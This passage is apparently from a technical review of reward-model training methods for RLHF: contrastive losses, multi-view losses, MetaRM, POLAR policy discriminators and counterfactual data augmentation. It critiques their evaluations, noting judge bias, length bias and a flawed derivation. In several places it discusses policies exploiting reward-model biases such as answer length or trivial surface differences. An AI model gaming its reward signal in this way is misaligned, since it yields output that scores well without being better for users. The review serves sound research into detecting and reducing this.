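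SimCSE's harmlessness score is hard to explain by its reward model's accuracy, which on HH was less than one point above the baseline's and only half a point above SwAV's. Yet SimCSE's policy beat plain PPO on 66 of 100 prompts, while SwAV's tied with it on 86. One of the paper's examples suggests a possible reason. A user who has asked for other words for "dumb" to describe a child asks for more. Plain PPO gives a stock 22-word refusal, saying that it cannot understand the question. SimCSE's policy refuses in 64 words, explaining that labelling children is unfair and suggesting tutoring. Neither answer gives the insult, so a win here may reflect a kinder or fuller refusal. If the two policies usually refused in these styles, a judge would prefer SimCSE on many prompts for the same reason, and the 100 prompts would provide much less information than 100 independent trials.

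The GPT-4 prompt that the group prints for summarization instructs the judge to assess the potential harm of two summaries and their effect on the user and on society, but does not mention accuracy or coverage. If the group ran that prompt, the contrastive methods' wins on this task do not measure summary quality in the usual sense. In the paper's example, the post is about a bridesmaid stranded in Memphis by a cancelled flight, but plain PPO's summary describes somebody's on-and-off sexual relationship. Either the plain policy sometimes wrote about the wrong post, or the group paired the post with the wrong output. Both would produce wins for the contrastive methods that have nothing to do with telling similar summaries apart.

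Two more sets of comparisons are weaker evidence for the contrastive losses than their large margins suggest. Against the starting model, which had learned only from example answers, the contrastive policies won 67 to 76 times on harmlessness, 39 to 51 times on helpfulness and 92 to 98 times on summaries. The table doesn't compare plain PPO with the starting model, so it is unclear how much of the margin comes from reinforcement learning in general. Against a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, the contrastive policies won 58 to 72 of the helpfulness comparisons and 82 to 91 of the summary comparisons. That test changes the training algorithm as well as the reward model, so the contrastive losses may not account for the whole margin.

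To check GPT-4 as a judge, two members of the team independently assessed 200 items, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other 93% of the time and with GPT-4 91% of the time. Both figures are far above the 63–77% agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI measured on their own preference data. The items may have been easy to judge, or the two annotators may have shared a standard because they were on the same team. In either case, the check shows little about how GPT-4 handles close calls.

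Chen and colleagues also present training curves as evidence that contrastive reward models make reinforcement learning more stable. Each curve plots a policy's reward as scored by the reward model it was trained on. These models use different scales, so the curves' heights and fluctuations can't be compared directly, and Chen and colleagues report no numerical measure of stability. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model in the contrastive runs, and they don't make clear whether they did the same for plain PPO.

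### MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and longer answers

The paper also uses two public benchmarks on which GPT-4 judges answers to general requests. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores each answer, and the paper also counts wins, losses and ties against plain PPO over 160 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, the measure is the win rate against plain PPO, whose own score is 50 by definition.

| Policy | MT-Bench score | MT-Bench wins / ties / losses | Arena-Hard win rate | Average tokens on Arena-Hard |
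|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.82 | – | 50.0 | 338 |
| SwAV | 6.22 | 56 / 78 / 26 | 54.9 | 395 |
| SwAV, difference version | 6.11 | 52 / 76 / 32 | 55.3 | 366 |
| SimCSE | 6.02 | 45 / 81 / 34 | 54.1 | 362 |
| SimCSE, difference version | 6.53 | 55 / 84 / 21 | 56.8 | 382 |

These gains are consistent across both benchmarks, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend only one or two points either way, so prompt sampling is unlikely to explain them. But SimCSE, which clearly did best on harmlessness, gained least on both benchmarks. It leads on MT-Bench by 11 wins, or 1.2 standard errors, while its difference version leads by 34 wins, or 3.9 standard errors.

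All four contrastive policies wrote longer answers than plain PPO, by 7% for SimCSE and 17% for SwAV. Ranking the five policies by length gives nearly the same order as ranking them by MT-Bench score, with only the top two swapped. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the group said it wanted to avoid this bias. It randomised which answer came first and told the judge in the prompt to ignore length. Randomising the order corrects for a preference for the first or second position, but not for a preference for longer answers.

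Longer answers can also be better answers, so the token counts leave two explanations open. The contrastive loss may have taught the reward model to recognise better content, or it may have strengthened a preference for length that the policy then exploited. The group could have separated these by checking whether its policies still won when their answers were no longer than plain PPO's. The paper's example of a helpful answer suggests that this check matters. Asked for words that rhyme with "pig", plain PPO offers six words, one of which rhymes. SwAV's difference version offers eight, two of which rhyme, and the paper credits it with superior understanding.

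### What the t-SNE plot can show

The paper's most direct evidence about representations is a pair of t-SNE plots, which show the vectors just before the scoring layer, projected into two dimensions, for responses in the HH validation set. The chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily in the baseline's plot and less in SimCSE's.

t-SNE does not draw distances to scale. For each point i it turns the distances to all other points into shares,

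p(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and σᵢ is a scale that the method sets for each point. It then arranges the points on the page so that nearby points there have a similar pattern of shares. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the shares stay the same and so do the possible plots.

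For example, suppose two clusters each have two points, with a distance of 1 within each cluster and 3 between them. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is the difference between these distances divided by the larger one, or (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance increases the distance within each cluster to 31.64 and the distance between them to 31.76, which lowers the score to 0.004. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

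Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove this property in general. Any t-SNE plot, however clean its clusters, could have come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. Nearly identical data can also give very different plots. They took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different plots. So the difference between the baseline and SimCSE plots could reflect a large change in the representations or a tiny one. Earlier proofs show that strongly separated clusters do appear as clusters in the plot, so the SimCSE plot is compatible with a real improvement. A silhouette score on the full vectors would have settled this, but the group reports none.

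Reducing the overlap between chosen and rejected responses is also a poor target. "Chosen" only means that a response was preferred in one comparison, and a chosen answer to a hard question may be worse than a rejected answer to an easy one. Suppose a model scores the chosen and rejected responses −2 and −3 on one prompt, and 3 and 2 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, even though the rejected response to the second prompt scores four points above the chosen response to the first. Chosen and rejected responses can therefore overlap heavily even under a perfect reward model. Accuracy is a more direct test of the same models, and SimCSE's accuracy advantage on HH was 0.89 points.

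### No test on close pairs

None of these experiments measures accuracy on close pairs separately, although the paper's argument is about responses that are hard to tell apart. If close pairs make up a fifth of the HH validation set, for example, SimCSE's published gain of 0.89 points could come entirely from a 4.5-point gain on close pairs or entirely from a 1.1-point gain on the easier ones.

A reward model may also have the drawback of scoring equally good responses differently, which accuracy on labelled pairs misses because every pair has a winner. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures two quantities. Discriminative ability is the probability that the model scores the better response higher by more than some tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that it scores two equally good responses within ε of each other. The paper's example is a request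 to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several right answers. Skywork, a public reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. At a tolerance of 3, Skywork's discriminative ability on this prompt was 83% and its specificity was 25%.

Because SimCSE also pushes equally good answers apart, it could plausibly lower specificity while raising accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran no test that would detect this. Viswanathan and colleagues instead use dropout to group responses. They apply it to a finished reward model to estimate how uncertain each score is, then group responses into clusters that share a single score. On a benchmark subset of equally good answers, this made popular reward models less likely to score the answers differently, but it modestly reduced the models'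 discriminative ability. They did not test contrastive training, but their results show that a model that spreads similar responses further apart can be a worse guide for a policy.

### The authors' explanation, and later work

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy gains are modest and offer two reasons. People's choices between responses are partly subjective, and dropout may remove information from the representations. Subjectivity is a reasonable explanation for HH, where the baseline's 73.69% is already close to the rate at which people agree with each other in similar data, but it explains less about WebGPT, where accuracy is near 60%. The dropout explanation fits the sensitivity test, in which accuracy fell steadily as the dropout rate rose from 0.05 to 0.5. They did not test rates below 0.05, so the best rate may be lower. They also note that other attempts to improve reward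 models, including Meta's for Llama 2, brought only slight increases. They suggest that the gains in helpfulness were small because training for helpfulness and for harmlessness may conflict.

The paper lists as limitations that it used a single model size and no new preference data, and that it covered only helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. It also acknowledges that its settings may not be optimal and that its choice of contrastive method was a preliminary attempt, made without a full comparison of alternatives. It does not list the lack of repeated seeds or the difference in batch size as limitations.

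No other group appears to have published a replication by October 2026, although a rerun in the appendix of an unrelated paper would be easy to miss. The clearest follow-up, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same laboratory, shares four authors with the 2024 paper, and also deals with training reward models on unreliable labels. It cites the contrastive work, but its main experiments compare its method with the ordinary ranking loss and three losses designed for noisy labels, not with SimCSE or SwAV. Its baseline scores 68.05% on HH with a smaller Llama 3 model, against 73.69% for Llama 2 in the 2024 paper, so the two papers' results cannot be compared directly.

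Other papers on reward-model losses use different baselines. *When Distance Distracts* (2025), which studies how distances between representations bias the ranking loss, compares its method with variants that add a margin, a minimum gap by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. The baselines in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) include a margin loss, label smoothing (which softens the training labels to reduce the effect of wrong ones) and ensembles of three models trained with different seeds.

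## Losses that use unlabelled responses from language models

Chen and colleagues tested contrastive losses that reuse responses people had already compared. A language model can easily write many more responses, and some researchers train reward models on these without anyone judging them. Their methods start from similar data, a few responses to one prompt, but use it in incompatible ways. Reward Learning on Policy trains the reward model to give similar representations to two of the policy's responses. MetaRM trains it to spread the responses' scores apart. Policy discriminators learn to treat two responses as alike if the same language model wrote both.

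One reason to use the policy's own responses is that they drift away from the responses people labelled. In AlpacaFarm, a public framework for testing RLHF methods, the average response grew from 278 to 637 characters during reinforcement learning. The reward model then has to score responses unlike those it learned from.

### Two policy responses as two views

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, first train a reward model and a policy in the ordinary way. They sample ten responses per instruction from that policy and retrain the reward model on the human comparisons plus these samples. Then they train a new policy, from the same starting model as before, against the retrained reward model. In one variant, the retraining loss is

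total loss = ranking loss + λ × L_M, with λ = 0.5

L_M = −I(z₁; z₂) + D_SKL( p(z|v₁) ‖ p(z|v₂) )

The two views, v₁ and v₂, each combine the same instruction with one of two responses from the policy. Two small networks turn the reward model's final-layer output for each view into a mean and a standard deviation for every component of a new vector. These define a bell-shaped distribution for each view, and z₁ and z₂ are random draws from the two distributions.

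Subtracting I(z₁; z₂), the mutual information between the draws, lowers the loss when z₁ is highly informative about z₂. Lang and colleagues estimate it with another small network, which learns to tell whether two draws belong to the same instruction. This term prevents the reward model from giving every response the same representation.

D_SKL, the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. If both have the same standard deviation s in every component, it equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². Two responses whose means are 0.6 apart add 0.18 to the loss when s is 1, and 4.5 when s is 0.2.

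Minimising L_M trains the model to keep what two responses to an instruction have in common (the instruction, its topic and the policy's habits) and to ignore what distinguishes them, even when one is right and the other wrong. This is the opposite of training it to tell similar responses apart.

L_M affects the scores less directly, because the reward head takes the representation itself as input, while L_M acts on the output of the two small networks. Those networks could drop a difference that the representation retains. The ranking loss also still separates the responses in each labelled pair.

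### When discarding the differences is safe

Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) introduced the multi-view loss in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. They show that it removes nothing useful if the two views are mutually redundant, meaning that neither adds information about the label y once you have seen the other: I(y; v₁ | v₂) = I(y; v₂ | v₁) = 0. Their example is two photographs of one object from different angles, labelled with the object's name, so details that appear in only one photograph can't matter to the label.

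A reward model's labels apply to individual responses, not to the instruction they share. Suppose a policy gets a sum right half the time and its attempts are independent. Whether response 1 is correct (y) is then one bit of information, which response 1 (v₁) supplies in full and response 2 (v₂) does not help predict. I(y; v₁ | v₂) is therefore one bit instead of zero, and the loss treats that bit as noise.

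Federici and colleagues also point out that the loss can remove more when the views have less in common, and nothing when they are identical. Dropout views are nearly identical, so the loss would discard little from them. Paraphrases of one response would come much closer to meeting the condition than two separately written responses, which may share only their subject.

There are still reasons to treat two samples from one policy as equal, as Lang and colleagues do. Many differences between such samples are trivial, such as the order of a list, and a policy can exploit a reward model that reacts to them. Treating the samples as equal is also a reasonable default if most of them are about equally good. Their loss might raise specificity but lower discriminative ability, in the terms Viswanathan and colleagues use. Lang and colleagues measured neither, and they report only policy scores for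 this variant.

The main results are win rates, which measure how often judges preferred the policy's answer to that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. All policies and reward models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

| Test | Instructions | PPO | Multi-view loss | Synthetic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | 805 | 46.8% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 805 | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
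| LLMBar | 100 | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

The multi-view loss beat PPO on every test, but by small margins. The gains on AlpacaFarm were 2.3 and 1.4 points, while a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gain on LLMBar was one instruction and the gain on Vicuna was three. Lang and colleagues took the AlpacaFarm baseline results from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may contribute to the gains there.

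Lang and colleagues also tested the parts of the loss. Without the divergence term, which removes differences between the two responses, the win rate was 48.1% on AlpacaFarm and 47.5% on LLMBar. Both are one point lower than with the full loss, a difference of about eight instructions on AlpacaFarm. SwAV's loss, with the two responses as the positive pair, reached 48.2% and 46.5%. A loss that only preserves information about each single response scored 44.4% on AlpacaFarm, below PPO. These results are too close together to establish Lang and colleagues' conclusion that their loss removes superficial information, but they do suggest that training the model to ignore differences between the two responses did not visibly harm the policy.

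### Preferences from the largest group of agreeing answers

The last column of the table comes from a companion method that drops the multi-view loss and turns the same samples into new training pairs. It groups the ten responses to each instruction by meaning, putting two responses together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. The confidence score is the share of responses in the largest group. If it is at least half, the method takes the highest-scoring response in that group as the preferred one and a random response from the other groups as the rejected one. Otherwise it skips the instruction. For example, it kept a request to explain why the sky is blue, which had a confidence of 0.6, and skipped a request to describe the life and reign of Charles II, which had a confidence of 0.1.

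AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator agreed with 59% of these labels, where chance would give 50%, so by that standard about four in ten are wrong. Agreement was 55% without the confidence threshold, 56% when the original reward model picked the better of two responses, and 52% when the policy picked it. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449 for the rejected ones, so the reward model could learn from these pairs to favour length.

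Agreement among responses is a good guide to correctness when a question has one right answer and the policy's mistakes vary. When the policy usually makes the same mistake, the responses with that mistake form the largest group, and the method labels them as preferred.

The two variants also conflict, because the multi-view loss pulls together any two responses to an instruction, while the synthetic preferences rank a response in the largest group above one outside it. Lang and colleagues define a general loss that includes both, but run them separately. Taking both views from the same group would fit Federici and colleagues' condition much better, because those responses should mean the same thing.

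### MetaRM: widening the scores before each ranking step

The Fudan group took the opposite approach to the policy's responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe MetaRM in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, and Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) present it separately in *MetaRM*. The method was motivated by a measurement in which they sampled two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference in score. The variance of these differences fell during reinforcement learning, which they interpret as the reward model losing its ability to distinguish responses. Another possible cause is that the policy's responses were becoming more alike, in which case a perfect reward model would also score them closer together.

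MetaRM measures the spread of scores with a difference function. For k responses to a prompt, with scores r₁ to r_k,

J = (2/k²) Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|), summed over all pairs with i < j

For two responses, this is half of σ(gap), so it is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.44 at a gap of 2, and never more than 0.5. Its slope falls from about 0.125 just above a gap of 0 to about 0.052 at a gap of 2, so raising J has the most effect on responses that the model scores almost equally.

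Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute J on a batch of unlabelled responses from the policy.
2. Move the reward model's weights θ a small step in the direction that raises J, giving θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
3. Compute the ranking loss L on a batch of labelled pairs, using θ′.
4. Take the gradient of that loss at θ′ and apply it to the original weights: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′).

Training discards θ′ after the fourth part, so the widening is temporary. The unlabelled responses affect the reward model only by changing the gradient that the labelled pairs produce.

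### Checking the derivation

Wang and colleagues argue that this procedure amounts to minimising L + η∇L·∇J, the ranking loss plus a term proportional to the dot product of the gradients of L and J. They say this gives more weight to labelled pairs that help widen the spread of scores. Their derivation has two errors.

The smaller error is a wrong sign. Lowering the ranking loss means moving along −∇L, and widening the scores means moving along +∇J. When these directions agree, ∇L·∇J is negative, but Wang and colleagues say the product is larger in that case. Minimising their combined objective would still favour agreement, so the error affects their explanation more than their aim.

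The larger error is that they treat a matrix, (1 + ηH_J)⁻¹, as a constant and drop it. Here H_J and H_L are the matrices of second derivatives of J and L. For small η,

gradient that the fourth part computes ≈ ∇L + ηH_L∇J

gradient of their combined objective = ∇L + ηH_L∇J + ηH_J∇L

The matrix they drop cancels the last term, which is the same order of size as the effect they want to explain.

For example, suppose a reward model has a single weight s, and two labelled responses differ by one unit of some feature. If people prefer the response with more of the feature, the score gap is s and L = −log σ(s). Two unlabelled responses also differ by one unit, so J = ½σ(s) while s is positive. At s = 1, an ordinary ranking step raises s by 0.269α. With η = 1, MetaRM first moves s temporarily to 1.098, and the gradient of L there gives a permanent increase of only 0.250α. This step is 7% smaller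 even though the label and the widening both favour a larger s. If people had preferred the response with less of the feature, the MetaRM step would lower s by 0.750α instead of 0.731α. In both cases the scores end up closer together than after an ordinary step.

The same holds for any linear reward head on fixed representations when the learning rate is small, because the ranking loss is convex for such a head. In a full network the loss is not convex, and the effect can be in either direction. Wang and colleagues report that the MetaRM reward model's score differences on held-out policy responses were clearly larger than the ordinary model's, after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. Their algebra does not explain this result, though it may hold in practice.

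### Why a wider spread does not show which response is better

J depends only on the size of each gap. Reversing the sign of every score would reverse every ranking but leave J unchanged, and doubling every score raises J without changing any ranking. If the model scores two responses 1.01 and 1.00, raising J widens the first response's lead, even if the 0.01 difference was an accident and the second response is better.

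In the MetaRM paper, Dou and colleagues define J as a measure of how well the reward model distinguishes responses to the same prompt, but a model can reach a high J with most pairs in the wrong order. The correct order has to come from the labelled pairs. MetaRM is designed for policies whose responses have drifted away from those pairs, so it widens the gaps between scores where the order is least certain.

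The policies improved, at least for a few rounds. In each round the group retrained the reward model on the original preference pairs, using samples from the latest policy, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each round's policy won against the starting model, and the rest were ties or losses.

| Round | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Harmlessness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Summaries, GPT-4 | Summaries, people |
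|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 48 | 39 | 44 | 51 | 54 |
| 2 | 65 | 63 | 62 | 65 | 55 | 57 |
| 3 | 69 | 72 | 73 | 69 | 67 | 63 |
| 4 | 64 | 68 | 67 | 65 | 78 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 72 | 69 |

Win rates fell by 4 to 8 points in the last round of every task, with both kinds of judge. If each figure comes from 100 prompts, as in the report's other GPT-4 tests, any one of these falls could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain all six, although the two kinds of judge probably read the same answers. Wang and colleagues treat the decline as an upper limit of the method. In the fourth round on dialogue, the reward kept rising while perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, also rose at first. They suggest that the reward was no longer entirely reliable by then. This could happen if errors in the order of the scores accumulated as the policy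 moved further from the labelled data, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

GPT-4 also preferred MetaRM's best rounds to plain PPO, by 54 comparisons to 15 on harmlessness, 65 to 5 on helpfulness and 62 to 31 on summaries. But by the best round, the model had been through reinforcement learning three or four times, while the training curves show a single run of plain PPO. The researchers also chose the best round by its win rate. Repeating plain PPO for as many rounds, with an ordinary reward model retrained each time, would separate the effect of MetaRM from that of extra training.

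MetaRM was designed to need no new labels. To test this, the experiments used unfamiliar prompts from two public datasets, Oasst1 for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness, but none of their preference labels. The resulting policies still beat both the starting model and plain PPO, with slightly lower win rates than on familiar prompts.

### Policy discriminators

A much larger project, POLAR (short for policy discriminative learning), trains a reward model to recognise which language model wrote a response. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, released it in July in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* and later presented it at NeurIPS. Shihan Dou, the lead author, also led the MetaRM paper.

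The idea starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. If π* is the best policy under a reward r, then

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt

where π_init is the starting policy, x the prompt and y the response. With β = 1, a response that the best policy is 20 times as likely to write as the starting policy has a reward 3.0 higher than one that both are equally likely to write. A reward can therefore express how much more typical a response is of a target policy. POLAR approximates this by giving the reward model a reference response from the target policy along with the response it has to score.

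Pre-training uses three responses to each prompt. One language model writes A₁ and A₂, and another writes B₁. The loss is

pre-training loss = −log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁) )

where r(A₁, A₂) is the score of A₂ with A₁ as the reference. This has the same form as the ranking loss, with "written by the same model" in place of "preferred by a person". In contrastive terms, A₁ is the anchor, A₂ the positive and B₁ the only negative.

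Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such text with 184 models: 53 base models, which continue a text, 53 chat models, and 78 checkpoints saved while training one base model. Base models and checkpoints wrote about 99% of the tokens, mostly by continuing passages from ordinary pre-training text. Training the 7-billion-parameter version, which started from an existing language model, took 175 hours on 912 graphics processors, or about 160,000 processor-hours.

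Fine-tuning then uses human rankings of three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. This stage took about half an hour on 16 processors.

On RMB, a public benchmark of 3,162 questions, the reward model is given the top-ranked response as a reference and has to score the second-ranked response above the third. The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model averaged 5.8 points higher than WorldPM, a conventional reward model about ten times its size. However, POLAR is designed to use the reference, and the conventional models were not trained to do so. Dou and colleagues tested the conventional models with and without the reference and reported the better result.

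Dou and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models and tested them on 20 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The average score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with POLAR and to 49.6 with WorldPM. The references for this training came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the policies might simply have learned to imitate those models. To check this, they trained three other policies directly on the same references, and the averages were 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than with POLAR.

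### Whether telling policies apart means telling quality apart

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, come closest to answering the question. The policy in this test is InternLM3, which averaged 56.5 on the 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 1.8B | Policy average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
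| Labels only | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels and reference | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Labels, reference and pre-training | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain in preference accuracy came from the reference answer. Pre-training raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.2. Without any human labels, the pre-trained 1.8-billion-parameter model reached 66.3%, compared with 65.5% for a general-purpose OpenAI text-embedding model that only measured how similar each response was to the reference. Learning to recognise policies, by itself, was thus about as useful for predicting preferences as measuring similarity to a good answer.

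Pre-training did improve the policies, by 3.1 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger. These results support Dou and colleagues' argument that accuracy on preference benchmarks is a poor predictor of a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning. Pre-training may have helped because it covers far more kinds of text than the labelled data, which would matter once the policy starts producing responses unlike the labelled ones.

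Recognising policies may overlap somewhat with judging quality, because the 78 checkpoints had trained for different lengths of time and telling them apart probably involves noticing better and worse writing. But the loss itself doesn't favour better writing. When a weak model writes A₁ and A₂, the loss trains the reward model to score the weak A₂ above a strong B₁. Only the choice of reference, and later the human rankings, indicate which policy is worth resembling. The reward model can also often tell policies apart by formatting, length or repetition. Dou and colleagues truncated responses that fell into repetitive loops but deliberately left signs of looping in the data, because it characterises some models.

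One of their examples shows the strength and weakness of this approach. The prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer giving three. Another one-sentence answer giving three scores −1.3, a correct answer that spells out the word first scores −6.5, and a one-sentence answer giving two scores −9.5. Both right answers score above the wrong one, but they are 5.1 points apart, while the longer one is only 3.0 points above the wrong answer. In a second example, a summary of *Dune* that nearly copies the reference but gets the plot wrong scores 0.8 points below an accurate summary with different wording, so the model does more than match words.

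Larger models also did better at the pre-training task. From 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the validation loss fell by about 9% for every tenfold increase in size (a power law with exponent −0.0425). That loss measures how well a model recognises policies, so the trend does not show that a larger model would rank close pairs better.

### What each positive pair makes the model ignore

A loss with positive pairs trains the model to ignore whatever differs between the two members of a pair. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24. The policy writes two responses, P, which gives the correct answer of 408, and Q, which gives 398. Another language model writes R, which also gives 408 but is worded differently from P.

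| Loss | Treated as alike | Treated as different | What the model learns to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE with dropout views | P and a noisy copy of P | P and Q, P and R | Noise inside the network |
| Multi-view loss | P and Q | Responses to different prompts | Whether the answer is right, along with wording |
| Policy discriminator, pre-training | P and Q | P and R | Quality differences within one model's responses |
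| MetaRM's difference function | Nothing | P and Q | Nothing, and it leaves the order to the existing scores |

The multi-view loss discards the only difference between P and Q that matters. Pre-training a policy discriminator with P as the reference is worse in this case, because it trains the model to score the wrong answer Q above the right answer R. Across many prompts the harm may be small, since style differences between models can dominate, and human rankings correct some of it afterwards. For similar responses from a single policy, though, the model has to learn which is better almost entirely from the labels.

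An auxiliary loss would work better if responses had the same quality within each positive pair and different quality within each negative pair. Grouping responses by meaning is one way to get positive pairs of roughly equal quality. Deliberately damaging a response is one way to make a negative pair that differs in quality, without asking people which response is better.

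## Using deliberately altered responses as negatives

Developers can also change the training data by altering one property of a response in a known direction and training the reward model on both versions. Rewording a response should leave its quality unchanged, while inserting an error or deleting a required step makes it worse. An original and its damaged copy therefore come with a label for which is worse, unlike two dropout views.

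Natural comparisons rarely isolate one property. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect of this using responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated preference labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight, and tested reward models on pairs in which the two ratings tended to move in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the ratings were uncorrelated in the training data to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs like the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly show the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. They recommend that developers vary such properties deliberately.

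### Which pairs should differ in score

Suppose the prompt asks when people first landed on the Moon, and there are three responses:

- A, the original: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969."
- B, with one wrong number: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1967."
- C, reworded but correct: "The Apollo 11 landing took place on 20 July 1969."

A and C should both score above B, and A and C should score the same. The ranking loss handles the first two requirements. For the tie, developers can average the ranking loss over both possible orders:

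tie loss = −½ [ log σ(r_A − r_C) + log σ(r_C − r_A) ]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. Suppose the reward model currently gives A 1.2, B 1.0 and C 0.6.

| Pair | Target | Current gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A higher | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C and B | C higher | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| A and C | Equal | 0.6 | 0.74 |

The model ranks A above B but ranks C, the reworded correct answer, below B, which suggests that it is scoring the phrasing. A test on A and B alone would miss this. Training only on that pair could make the problem worse, because the model can lower the loss by favouring the original text. That shortcut doesn't work for C and B, since both are altered copies. *DynaCF* (2026) uses this comparison to measure sensitivity to surface features. It replaces the chosen response with a reworded one, then records the change in the score gap (0.6 here) and whether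 the preference flips (here it does). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, crosses correctness with style in a similar way.

The same three responses can also be used in a contrastive loss, with A as the anchor, C as the positive and B as the negative. Because B differs from A by only one digit, its representation will often be closer to A's than C's will. If B's cosine similarity to A is 0.97 and C's is 0.90, the loss at a temperature of 0.05 is 1.62, and it pushes B away from A strongly. SimCSE would push both B and C away from A. Using C as the positive corrects that, but the ranking loss is still needed to score A above B.

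### Edits written by a language model

A short program can change a number, but making an answer less relevant or less complete usually takes a language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome that uses Gemini 2.0 Flash for this. Gemini lists the properties that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality, then rewrites the answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing little else. Each original and its rewrite form a pair for the ranking loss. Crome also attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers and uses the tie loss to train the reward model to score them equally, because neither answers the question. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

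They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons. Its Chat-Hard part comes closest to testing subtle differences. The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models that score each response separately. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, adds comparisons that do not depend on the question.

| Starting model | RewardBench average: ordinary / RRM / Crome | Chat-Hard: ordinary / RRM / Crome |
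|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 | 58.9 / 69.2 / 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 72.7 / 78.2 / 80.8 | 46.3 / 59.7 / 58.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 65.5 / 67.0 / 72.5 | 38.3 / 49.3 / 53.6 |

Crome gained 7 to 15 points over ordinary training on Chat-Hard, far more than SimCSE or SwAV gained on any test set. But most of that gain does not depend on careful edits, because RRM beat Crome on Chat-Hard with two of the three starting models. Crome's clearest advantage over RRM was on safety, where it scored 6 to 11 points higher.

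Some edits change only style, so labeling the edited response as worse requires more care. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to add one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then trained existing reward models to score the chosen response above the rewritten one, and compared each model's preferences with the majority preference of three people on 100 edited pairs per feature. Disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and the models' average RewardBench accuracy barely changed. The drop came mainly from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

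They attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The ordinary models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did. In a sample of the original training data, people picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. But every new pair put the added structure on the losing side, which trains the model to penalize structure. The tie loss on two versions of the same answer is better suited to making a model ignore a feature.

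### A linear head trained on edited captions

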